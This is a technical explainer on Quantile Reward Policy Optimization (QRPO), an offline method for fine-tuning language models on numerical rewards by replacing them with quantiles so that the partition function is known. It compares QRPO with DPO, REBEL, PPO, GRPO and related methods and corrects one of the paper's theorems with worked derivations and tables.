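# Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO): training language models offline on absolute rewards

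## Why offline training relied on pairs of answers

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) is a method for fine-tuning large language models on numerical rewards. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) introduced it at EPFL in Switzerland in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. Developers use the method in the last stage of training, when a model can already follow instructions, to make its answers score better on some measure of quality. The score may come from a reward model, a second network that grades answers, or from a direct check such as the share of unit tests that a generated program passes.

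QRPO trains offline, on answers that already exist, and learns from one scored answer at a time. The best-known earlier offline methods compared two answers to the same prompt. They did this because the formula for the ideal model contains a constant that nobody can compute directly for a language model. Subtracting one answer's equation from the other's cancels that constant.

### The objective and its solution

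A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Seen this way it is a policy, written π(y|x). The model before this training stage is the reference policy, π_ref(y|x). Pushing the reward R(x,y) as high as possible would soon carry the policy into text that the reward model grades badly, or collapse it onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference:

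maximize over π: E[R(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio, log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree. The regularization strength β sets its weight, and a smaller β allows a larger change from the reference policy π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

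Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β), summed over all answers y

Z(x) is the partition function, the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy π does not affect the first term, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So π* is optimal, and the objective's maximum for that prompt is β log Z(x), which several papers call the optimal value, V*(x).

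Take a prompt with only three possible answers, and set β = 1.

| Answer | π_ref | Reward R | exp(R/β) | π_ref × exp(R/β) | π* | R − β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives π*. The last column is the calibrated target. Taking logarithms of the solution shows that β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy equals exactly this number:

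β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = R(x,y) − β log Z(x)

The optimal policy makes answer B slightly less likely, even though B's reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.7. Knowing whether an answer should become more or less likely therefore requires Z as well as the reward.

### Why Z is out of reach

The sum is easy to calculate by hand for three answers, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, which is far too many to sum. Z can instead be estimated by sampling, because it is the average of exp(R/β) over answers from the reference policy. This estimate is unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.1, the exponential is 1 for answer A, about 22,000 for B and about 485 million for C, and C contributes nearly all of a Z of about 97 million. If four answers are drawn from the reference policy, there is a 41% chance that none of them is C, and the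 estimate is then too low by a factor of more than 4,000. Training needs only β log Z, and the logarithm reduces the error, but the estimate is still at most 1.0 when the true value is 1.84.

Z can be even harder to estimate with real rewards, because very good answers may be far rarer than one in five. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

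Reinforcement learning routinely subtracts a baseline from rewards. The choice of baseline doesn't change the average gradient when the policy in training generates the answers itself, but it can when the answers come from elsewhere. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that, with such answers, replacing the term with some other function of the prompt biases the update. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) works out the direction of the error. A baseline that is too low leads to a more cautious policy than π*, while one that is too high leads to a more aggressive policy, which tends to collapse onto few answers.

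### How a second answer removes Z

Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Write the equation for two answers to one prompt:

R(x,y₁) = β log [π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β log Z(x)

R(x,y₂) = β log [π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + β log Z(x)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves

R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂) = β log [π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]

In the toy case, the targets for C and A differ by 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, which is their difference in reward. Any method that trains on this difference can ignore Z. Matrenok and colleagues use the term "policy fitting" for training a model towards the known formula for π*, which DPO and REBEL both do by training on such differences. Below, ℓ(y) is the log-ratio of the model in training, log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

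Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from human judgements of which answer is better. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that y_w beats y_l is σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)), σ being the logistic function. Putting log-ratios in place of rewards gives a loss with no reward in it:

DPO: −log σ(β ℓ(y_w) − β ℓ(y_l))

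If many people judged each pair, the share of votes would reflect the size of the reward gap. C would beat A 88% of the time and B 73% of the time. A single label records only which answer won, so when the labels come from a reward model, as in the QRPO experiments, a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 2 produce the same label. The loss also keeps falling as the two log-ratios move apart, so a single label gives training no stopping point.

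REBEL, by Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, keeps the size of the gap. It fits the difference in rewards by least squares:

REBEL: (β ℓ(y₁) − β ℓ(y₂) − [R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)])²

Gao and colleagues designed REBEL as an iterative algorithm. In each round, the current policy generates at least one answer in each pair and replaces π_ref. The offline version of REBEL in the QRPO comparison consists of only the first round, with a fixed reference policy.

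SimPO departs further from the formula. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that DPO trains a ratio to the reference policy, although at generation time only the model's own probabilities count. In their DPO runs, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Their loss uses that average directly, dividing by the number of tokens |y|, and requires the winner to lead by a margin γ:

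SimPO: −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

SimPO has no reference model and no KL term, so β is only a scale factor. A small learning rate and varied data have to keep the model near its starting point. Like DPO with one label per pair, SimPO uses a numerical reward only to determine which answer won.

All three losses use only the gap between two answers and discard the level. If the data for the toy prompt contain only A and B, the optimal policy lowers the probability of both, B by a little and A by a lot, but REBEL's loss is equally low if B rises and A falls, provided that the gap is right. Over all possible answers, the level would follow from the probabilities summing to one, but a pair or two per prompt does not determine it. Matrenok and colleagues make this their main argument for absolute rewards. They argue that two good answers in a pair compete with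 each other, and that training on pairs often lowers the probability of both, which lets probability move to answers that the data do not cover. They add that an absolute reward carries strictly more information than a relative one, but the level of a reward is meaningful only in comparison with β log Z, because adding the same number to every reward for a prompt multiplies Z by a matching factor and leaves π* unchanged.

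### PPO and GRPO: absolute rewards, fresh samples

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this stage, also avoids Z, but it does so by increasing the objective step by step without using the formula for the solution. The current policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a gradient step makes the better ones more likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount in one update. PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts the expected reward, which serves as the baseline. Gao and colleagues count four large models held in memory: policy, reference, critic and reward model.

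*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group.

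PPO and GRPO accept any numerical reward, but they need online data, which means sampling answers from the model throughout training. Policy fitting also works with off-policy data, which the model produced before training, and with offline data, which came from another source. In practice, even PPO and GRPO often train on answers from a slightly older version of the model, because large training systems generate text and update weights in parallel. They correct for the mismatch with probability ratios.

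### Earlier attempts with single answers

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained on single answers labelled only as desirable or undesirable. Its loss passes β(ℓ(y) − z₀) through a logistic curve for a desirable answer and flips the sign for an undesirable one. The reference point z₀, shared by all examples in a small batch, estimates how far the policy has moved overall. The loss has no term for the prompt's own Z. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even in a test with one answer per prompt, so pairs were clearly not necessary. But KTO does not fit π*, and it can use a numerical score only after someone turns it into a label or a weight.

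Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, does take numerical rewards, and it faces Z squarely. It treats β log Z(x) as an unknown function V(x) and learns it together with the policy:

DRO: (R(x,y) − V(x) − β ℓ(y))²

If the data cover every answer that the reference policy can give, the only joint minimum of the DRO loss is the optimal policy with the correct V. However, V needs a separate network. When the policy and V shared one, the win rate over the starting model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%. Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, where it beat KTO, and they describe their study as limited in tasks and scale.

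With several answers per prompt, the extra network is unnecessary. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AGRO, which uses the fact that R − β log(π*/π_ref) is the same for every answer to a prompt. AGRO minimizes the variance of that quantity across a group of answers, regardless of how they were generated. With two answers, this amounts to a regression on reward differences much like REBEL's. Tang and colleagues use DRO's loss when there is only one answer.

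*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, May 2025), published two months before QRPO, presents A*-PO, which does estimate Z. A*-PO draws N = 8 answers per prompt from the reference policy and computes V̂(x) = β log of the average of exp(R/β). The policy then generates one answer per prompt, and training minimizes (β ℓ(y) − [R(x,y) − V̂(x)])².

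The reward here is binary (1 for a correct solution, 0 otherwise), so eight samples can be enough, compared with about 10⁴⁰ for normally distributed rewards. With a binary reward, Z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β), where p is the probability that the reference policy solves the problem, and no rare, huge reward can dominate the sum. The estimate is sound as long as p is not close to zero.

However, the implementation departs from the derivation by using β = 0.5 to estimate V̂ and β = 0.001 in the loss. For a problem with p = 1/4, the exact solution at β = 0.001 multiplies the probability of each correct answer by almost 4, a log-ratio of about 1.4. Using the two different values instead gives V̂ ≈ 0.48 and a target log-ratio of about 520, which no policy can reach. The target then only pushes the policy in the right direction, rather than serving as a value to fit. Sakhi and colleagues similarly find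 that a larger β in the estimate moves the baseline towards the plain group average, and that the method's stability in practice depends on this.

### Did absolute rewards require online training?

The abstract of the QRPO paper states that alignment with absolute rewards "has so far required online, on-policy algorithms such as PPO and GRPO". Taken literally, this is wrong, because DRO had trained offline on single answers with numerical rewards a year earlier, as the paper's related work section describes. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their experiments because training two networks jointly sacrifices the simplicity they wanted, and because no open implementation existed. Those are fair reasons for skipping a baseline, but they do not show that online algorithms were required.

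As published, A*-PO fits the claim because its second stage samples answers from the current policy. But its loss does not depend on sampling from that policy. Brantley and colleagues note that if V* is exact, the optimal policy minimizes the loss whatever distribution the answers come from.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues used this in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026). Their method, OAPL, applies the same loss to answers from an older copy of the policy, which also serves as the reference. In a coding experiment, they generated eight answers per prompt, discarded the prompts with no correct answer, and trained for about 400 updates without new samples. They then repeated the procedure once with fresh data. The resulting model matched DeepCoder, which was trained with GRPO, but used about 200,000 generated answers instead of 650,000. So off-policy training on absolute rewards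 works with an estimated Z, at least for pass-or-fail rewards and with separate values of β for the estimate and the loss.

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) combines on-policy and off-policy data in one loss, but it still uses numerical rewards for the fresh samples and preference pairs for the off-policy data.

A narrower version of the QRPO claim still holds, because none of these predecessors fitted π* offline from single answers with numerical rewards while training only one network. They also left open the hard case in which graded rewards have a long upper tail and β is small, so a handful of samples gives a poor estimate of Z. QRPO replaces the reward with the answer's rank among the reference policy's answers, which makes Z known in advance.

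## Turning rewards into quantiles to get an exact target

Because the partition function Z(x) is an average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's answers, it depends on those answers only through their rewards:

Z(x) = E[exp(r/β)], with r the reward of an answer drawn from π_ref

Statisticians call this the moment generating function of the reward distribution, evaluated at 1/β, and textbooks list it for common distributions. If the rewards for a prompt followed a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Z would be exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), which requires no sampling. Z is hard to compute because the reward distribution is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt, not because there are so many possible answers. Matrenok and colleagues therefore replace the reward with one whose distribution they know.

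### The quantile reward and the loss

The replacement is the quantile reward, the share of the reference policy's answers whose reward is no higher than that of the given answer:

R_q(x,y) = Pr[R(x,y′) ≤ R(x,y)], with y′ drawn from π_ref

When rewards are continuous, so that ties practically never occur, the quantile rewards of the reference policy's own answers are uniform between 0 and 1. A random reference answer has a 30% chance of landing in the bottom 30%, and the same goes for any other share. The average of exp(R_q/β) is then a simple integral:

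Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Neither the prompt nor the reward model appears in this formula, so one constant serves the whole dataset. QRPO puts it into the equation for the optimal policy and fits that equation by least squares, one answer at a time:

QRPO: (R_q(x,y) − β log Z_q − β ℓ(y))²

For small β, exp(1/β) is too large for standard number formats, so the implementation drops the −1 and uses β log Z_q ≈ 1 + β log β. The loss becomes

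(R_q(x,y) − β log β − 1 − β ℓ(y))²

At β = 0.1 the shortcut changes the target by less than 0.00001, but it fails for large β. At β = 1 it gives a threshold of 1 instead of the exact 0.54, so no answer would gain probability.

Any increasing rescaling of the original reward leaves the quantile unchanged, so a given β means the same thing for a reward model and for a test suite. However, the quantile doesn't preserve how far apart rewards are. An answer slightly better than anything the reference policy writes and one that is far better both get a quantile of 1. The quantile is also relative, since it compares an answer with the reference policy's answers instead of a partner in the dataset. "Absolute reward" therefore describes QRPO's input better than the signal the model trains on. But QRPO still uses how high each answer's quantile is, which pairwise losses discard.

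### A worked example

With β = 0.1, Z_q is about 2,203 and β log Z_q is 0.770. If the reference policy has written five answers to a prompt, they give a rough estimate of the quantile of any new answer.

| Reference answers matched or beaten | Quantile | Calibrated target | Target ratio π/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.0 | −0.770 | 0.0005 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −0.570 | 0.003 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.370 | 0.025 |
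| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | −0.170 | 0.18 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.030 | 1.35 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.230 | 10.0 |

Dividing the calibrated target by β gives the target log-ratio, and the exponential of that is the target ratio. Every log-ratio is zero when training starts, so the first updates raise an answer's probability if its quantile is above 0.770 and lower it if the quantile is below. The updates weaken as the log-ratio nears its target and reverse direction if it overshoots.

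If two good answers to the same prompt have quantiles 0.95 and 0.85, QRPO raises their probabilities to about 6.1 and 2.2 times their reference values. DPO would only raise the first answer's probability relative to the second's.

The threshold rises as β shrinks, to 0.954 at β = 0.01 and 0.993 at β = 0.001. The top 23% of the reference policy's answers should gain probability at β = 0.1, but only the top 5% at 0.01 and fewer than 1% at 0.001. Training runs by Matrenok and colleagues fit this pattern. In an offline dataset of chosen and rejected answers, the chosen ones had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At β = 0.1, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 0.01 and below, where the threshold is above the chosen answers' average quantile, both became less likely.

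### What the optimal policy looks like

For small β, the ratio in the last column of the table has a simple form:

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(R_q/β)/Z_q ≈ (1/β) exp(−(1 − R_q)/β)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of a top-ranked answer by about 1/β, the largest increase any answer can get, however extreme its original reward. This keeps an unusually high score from the reward model from raising an answer's probability without limit. The multiplier shrinks by a factor of e each time the quantile drops by β. At β = 0.1, half of the optimal policy's answers come from the top 7% of the reference policy's answers, ranked by reward.

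The distance from the top, 1 − R_q, averages β under the optimal policy. The average quantile is therefore 1 − β, which is also the chance that an answer from the optimal policy beats one from the reference policy. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and averaging gives the KL divergence:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≈ log(1/β) − 1

At β = 0.1, the win rate is 90% and the KL divergence is 1.30. The objective's best value is therefore 0.90 − 0.1 × 1.30 = 0.77, which equals the threshold, as expected. The divergence grows slowly as β shrinks, reaching only 5.9 at β = 0.001. For a raw reward with a standard normal distribution, it would be 1/(2β²), which is already 50 at β = 0.1.

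These figures are close to those of Best-of-N sampling, which needs no training. The model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. With continuous rewards, Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile q by N q^(N−1), which is at most N. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives its win rate over the reference policy as N/(N+1) and its KL divergence as log N − (N−1)/N.

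| Policy | Win rate over π_ref | KL divergence | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 90.0% | 1.30 | 10 |
| Best-of-9 | 90.0% | 1.31 | 9 |
| Best-of-11 | 91.7% | 1.49 | 11 |

Matrenok and colleagues describe the QRPO optimum as an approximate Best-of-N policy with N = 1/β + 1, which is 11 at β = 0.1. That formula is exact when the reward is the logarithm of the quantile. When the reward is the quantile itself, N = 1/β − 1 is a closer match, though at β = 0.001 using 999 instead of 1,001 makes little difference.

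Gui and colleagues also prove that no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher win rate than the exponential form that QRPO targets. Best-of-N comes very close to this limit, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) reports the same result in worked examples. However, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that Best-of-N is near-optimal for win rate but suboptimal for expected reward. QRPO's objective therefore differs from that of someone who cares about rare, exceptionally good answers.

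Matrenok and colleagues show that k rounds of training at a given β, each using the previous round's policy as the new reference, lead to the same optimum as one round at β/k. Their proof assumes a fixed reward. But quantiles depend on the reference policy, and if each round recomputes them, the caps on an answer's increase in probability multiply. After two rounds at β = 0.1, a top answer can be 100 times as likely as at the start, compared with 20 times after a single round at β = 0.05.

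### Reshaping the quantile

A uniform reward may not suit every task. QRPO allows any increasing function f of the quantile in its place, as long as the new partition function is finite:

Z_f = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt

If the integral has no closed form, a computer can evaluate it once for each β, since it is the same for every prompt. Matrenok and colleagues list several solutions, and three are shown below with their effects at β = 0.1. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns uniform quantiles into normally distributed rewards.

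| f(t) | Partition function | Reference answers that gain | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | β(exp(1/β) − 1) | top 23% | 10 |
| log t | β/(β + 1) | top 21% | 11 |
| Φ⁻¹(t) | exp(1/(2β²)) | about 1 in 3.5 million | unlimited |

The logarithm gives exactly Best-of-11. The last row shows that β has to change with the scale of f. Φ⁻¹ with β ≈ 0.62 gives the same KL divergence as the plain quantile with β = 0.1. Its win rate is 87% instead of 90%, but its average reward on the normal scale is higher. Φ⁻¹ also fails in practice when an answer beats every sampled reference answer, because the estimated quantile is then 1 and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite.

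Why do t and log t, which look so different, lead to nearly the same policy? At small β almost all the probability sits just below t = 1, where any smooth function with a non-zero slope is close to a straight line. An appendix to the QRPO paper turns this into a theorem. It first shifts and rescales two such functions f and g, along with their β, so that both have value 0 and slope 1 at t = 1. It then derives

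KL(π_f ‖ π_g) = β(g″(1) − f″(1)) + O(β²)

and concludes that the two optimal policies converge as β shrinks.

This formula cannot be right, because swapping f and g flips the sign of the leading term, and a KL divergence is never negative. For example, with f(t) = t − 1 and g(t) = log t, the formula gives −0.1 at β = 0.1. The proof misuses Laplace's method, which approximates an integral by a series of terms computed at the point where the integrand peaks. It keeps the first term and drops the third because the third has a factor of β³, but the third term's coefficient grows like 1/β², so that term contributes β(f″(1) − g″(1)) and cancels the first exactly.

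The correct leading term takes only a few lines. Write t = 1 − βu. Under both policies, u follows approximately an exponential distribution with mean 1. The log-ratio between the two policies is (β/2)(f″(1) − g″(1))u² plus a constant. For two nearly equal distributions, the KL divergence is half the variance of their log-ratio, and the variance of u² is 24 − 4 = 20. So

KL(π_f ‖ π_g) ≈ (5/2)(f″(1) − g″(1))²β²

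The theorem's conclusion therefore survives, and convergence is faster than the paper states, quadratic in β instead of linear. For t and log t at β = 0.1 the new formula gives 0.025. Integrating directly gives 0.035 in one direction and 0.020 in the other. (The logarithm is infinite at t = 0, which strictly puts it outside the theorem, but that region contributes almost nothing.)

Transforms with equal optima can still train differently. In preliminary experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, log t did slightly worse than the plain quantile, which they attributed to optimization dynamics. One plausible reason is that the KL divergence averages over the optimal policy's answers, where poor ones are rare, while the training loss averages over the dataset, where they may be common. At quantile 0.2 and β = 0.1, the calibrated target is −0.57 for t and −1.37 for log t, so the logarithm directs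 more of the training toward suppressing bad answers.

### Where the partition function stops being exact

The quantiles are uniformly distributed, and the formula for Z_q holds, only if no rewards tie. A pass-or-fail reward is the extreme case. Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's answers pass. Every failing answer ties with all the other failures and gets quantile 0.8, and every passing answer gets 1. With the continuous formula at β = 0.1, the target for passing answers is ten times their probability under the reference policy, or 200%, which is impossible. The target for failing answers is 1.35 times their probability under the reference policy, so the two targets add up to 3.08 instead of 1.

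For such rewards, Matrenok and colleagues give a discrete formula, which weights each possible reward by how often it occurs. Here it gives

Z = 0.8 exp(0.8/β) + 0.2 exp(1/β) ≈ 6,790

The target ratio is now 3.24 for passing answers and 0.44 for failing ones, so the pass rate rises from 20% to 65% and the probabilities sum to one. However, the frequencies have to be estimated by sampling for each prompt, so there is no longer a single known constant. The paper recommends this formula when there are fewer than about ten possible rewards, but does not establish how much noise it adds.

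The discrete formula corrects Z, but the quantile still has another weakness. The difference in quantile between passing and failing equals the reference policy's pass rate. If that policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time, a failure has quantile 0.99 and a success 1.00. At β = 0.1, the optimal pass rate is then only 1.1%, compared with 99.5% under the raw reward of 0 or 1. Success therefore earns the least extra reward over failure on problems where successes are rarest and most informative. Counting a tie as half a win would make the gap 0.5 for every pass rate.

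Partial ties cause the same error on a smaller scale. The definition counts ties in an answer's favour, so they can only raise quantiles. The true Z is therefore never below the continuous value, and targets computed from the continuous value are never too low. Matrenok and colleagues treat the share of unit tests passed as continuous. Using up to 100 tests allows many possible values, but there are still ties if many solutions to one problem fail every test. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* has a related example for Best-of-N, in which the win rate approaches 0.75 and the KL divergence approaches log 2 as N grows, whereas under the continuous formulas they would approach 1 and infinity.

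### Earlier work with the same optimum

Most of this derivation had appeared before. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO, whose reward is the probability that people prefer an answer to one drawn from a comparison policy. If that policy is π_ref and people always prefer the answer with the higher reward, this is the quantile reward, and the optimal policy is the one QRPO fits. They wanted a bounded reward to avoid a weakness in DPO. When one answer is always preferred to another, the optimum under the Bradley–Terry model gives the other answer zero probability, however large β is. But IPO still trains on pairs of answers so that Z cancels.

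*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO; Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) fits each answer's log-ratio to its win rate against the current policy instead of training on pairs, using a squared loss with the same structure as QRPO's. In each round, the current policy generates several answers per prompt, and a preference model compares them. An appendix derives the partition function for the case where the answers have a strict order, giving log Z = log((e^η − 1)/η). This is the same as QRPO's formula when η = 1/β, and it predates QRPO by more than a year.

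In training, Wu and colleagues replaced log Z with η/2, the value for preferences no more consistent than coin flips, because they wanted to allow for cyclic human preferences. This puts the threshold at a win rate of 0.5, whereas the strict-order formula would put it at 0.993 for η around 1,000, as in their experiments. Under a strict order, SPPO's targets therefore do not describe a possible policy, and the constant works as a baseline rather than a normalizer.

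Gui and colleagues derived the optimal policy, π_ref exp(cR_q)/Z with c = 1/β, along with its exact win rate and KL divergence. They then trained a model to imitate Best-of-N, using the best and worst of n samples, rather than fitting it to this formula. Transforming the quantile also has a precedent in *InfAlign* (2024), which converts rewards to a calibrated scale whose distribution does not depend on the policy or the reward model. It then applies a function suited to how the model will be used, such as with Best-of-N sampling, and optimizes the result with reinforcement learning.

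*BOND* (2024) and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* also train a model to imitate Best-of-N, which corresponds to the log-quantile reward. Both do so by matching distributions, and *BOND* samples from the policy throughout training. The QRPO paper discusses both, but its preprint does not cite SPPO, BoNBoN or *InfAlign*.

The quantile reward, its optimal policy and the formula for Z were already in the literature. QRPO combines them, using the exact constant Z as the normalizer in a regression on single answers, which may come from any source and need only a numerical reward. It also extends the constant to any transformation with a finite integral.

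## Running the method: data, settings and warning signs

QRPO needs a set of prompts, each with at least one answer, and a way to score answers. It differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning mostly in the steps before training starts.

### From prompts to loss

The answers can come from an existing dataset or from the starting model, and Matrenok and colleagues tried both. For chat, they used Magpie-Air, with 98,000 training prompts answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 prompts answered by a mix of models. The reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. For code, they used 2,641 LeetCode problems and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. They dropped examples longer than 2,048 tokens, their reward model's limit, because the score of a truncated answer means little.

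Some runs began with supervised fine-tuning on the better answers in the dataset. In these runs the fine-tuned model is π_ref, so the reference answers have to come from it rather than the original model.

The next step is to sample n reference answers per prompt and score them. The sampling uses temperature 1 and top-p 1, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours likely tokens and a lower top-p removes unlikely ones, so either would give the quantiles of a different policy. In early experiments, such settings made the reference rewards less varied and the trained models worse.

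The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
# once, before training
for each prompt x:
    sample n answers from π_ref (temperature 1, top-p 1)
    S[x] = the rewards of these n answers
for each training answer y to x:
    q   = share of S[x] that is ≤ reward(x, y)
    ref = log π_ref(y|x), summed over the tokens of y

# training, starting from π = π_ref
for each batch of training answers:
    error = q − (1 + β log β) − β (log π(y|x) − ref)
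    update π to reduce the mean of error²
```

β appears only in the training loop, so trying another value requires no new samples. A new reward model requires new scores but no new text.

The reference answers can also be used for training, which saves work. But each answer is then compared with itself and always ties, which raises its estimated quantile by (1 − q)/n on average, where q is the true quantile and n is the number of reference answers per prompt. The LeetCode runs trained on the same 20 answers per problem that supplied the reference rewards, so the average shift there is at most 0.05. With n = 1, each answer would be compared only with itself, and every estimated quantile would be 1.

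The authors' PyTorch loss does the same calculation. Their code builds on TRL, Hugging Face's library for this stage of training, and also implements DPO, REBEL and SimPO. As of July 2026, CLAIRE Lab, the EPFL group behind QRPO, listed the official repository as public on GitHub. According to the paper, the repository contains the scripts for generating data, training and plotting, and a sandbox for running generated programs.

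Matrenok and colleagues also list bugs they found in common libraries. TRL's supervised trainer used to leave the end-of-sequence token out of the loss when the same token served as padding, so models never learned to stop. Its DPO code added a second end-of-sequence token to answers that already had one, and this bug had not been fixed when they wrote the paper. QRPO sums log-probabilities over all tokens of an answer, so an extra token directly changes the log-ratio.

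The main experiments used these settings:

| Data | Reference answers n | Values of β tried |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air | 1 | 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 |
| UltraFeedback | 3 | 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 |
| LeetCode | 20 | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 |

Each run made one pass through the data, with a peak learning rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Each batch held 128 pairs of answers so that all methods took the same number of steps, but QRPO treated the two answers in a pair as separate examples. The larger β for code was chosen because gains on fixed data were expected to carry over less well to newly generated programs.

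### How many reference answers

The estimated quantile is the share of n comparisons that an answer wins or ties, so its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing this by β gives the resulting error in the target log-ratio, shown in the last column in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

| n | Error at q = 0.5 | Error at q = 0.9 | Error at q = 0.99 | Log-ratio error at q = 0.9, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
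| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

These errors are large for small n, but training can still work because a squared loss fits the average of noisy targets, and the average estimate equals the true quantile. The noise slows learning but doesn't bias it. This holds only for the plain quantile. If f is the logarithm, the average target is biased, and an estimated quantile of 0 gives a target of minus infinity. An answer from π_ref would get an estimate of 0 a quarter of the time with three reference answers, and about 5% of the time with 20. Adding one to both the number of wins and the number of comparisons, or similar smoothing, would keep the target finite.

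Matrenok and colleagues measured the effect of n, the number of reference answers, by training Llama 8B on Magpie-Air prompts and scoring the trained model's new answers with ArmoRM. The reward rose steadily with n when the training answers came from the starting model, but n hardly mattered when they came from the dataset, whose answers a stronger model had written. On their project page, they therefore recommend one to three reference answers for good offline data.

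Which data worked better depended on β. At β = 0.1, the model's own answers beat the dataset's with relatively few reference answers, and their lead grew with the number of references, n. At β = 0.003, the dataset's answers gave the highest reward of the whole experiment, and the model's own answers needed many references to get close to that reward. The error bars appear to reflect only repeated sampling at test time, since repeating the training runs was too expensive, according to the paper. If so, they leave out the random variation from sampling the reference answers, which matters most when n is small.

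A small β calls for a larger n partly because it raises the threshold an answer must clear to gain probability. At β = 0.1, the top 23% of the starting model's answers should gain probability. With four references, an answer clears the threshold only if it beats all four, and one in five does, which is close to the right share. At β = 0.003, only the top 1.7% should gain probability, and it takes about 56 references before beating them all is that rare.

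The paper's explanation for the flat curve on offline data is less convincing. It claims that good answers fall in the thin upper tail of the reference rewards, where more samples add no precision. But the error shrinks as 1/√n at every quantile, and at the 0.9 quantile it is still 60% of its size at the median. Perhaps training on a stronger model's text helps enough that noise in the text's scores matters little. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

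All Magpie-Air results in the main comparison used n = 1, which makes the quantile reward either 0 or 1. The reward then shows only whether ArmoRM scored the answer at least as high as one answer from the starting model. This is much closer to KTO's labels of desirable and undesirable than to a graded reward. The results therefore support training on single answers with a known Z, but they are weak evidence that QRPO benefits from the size of an absolute reward.

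### Does estimating Z directly take 10⁴⁰ samples?

The case for quantiles rests partly on the claim that a direct estimate of Z is hopeless. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, Matrenok and colleagues derive the error of the estimate when n is large:

standard deviation of log Ẑ ≈ √((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n)

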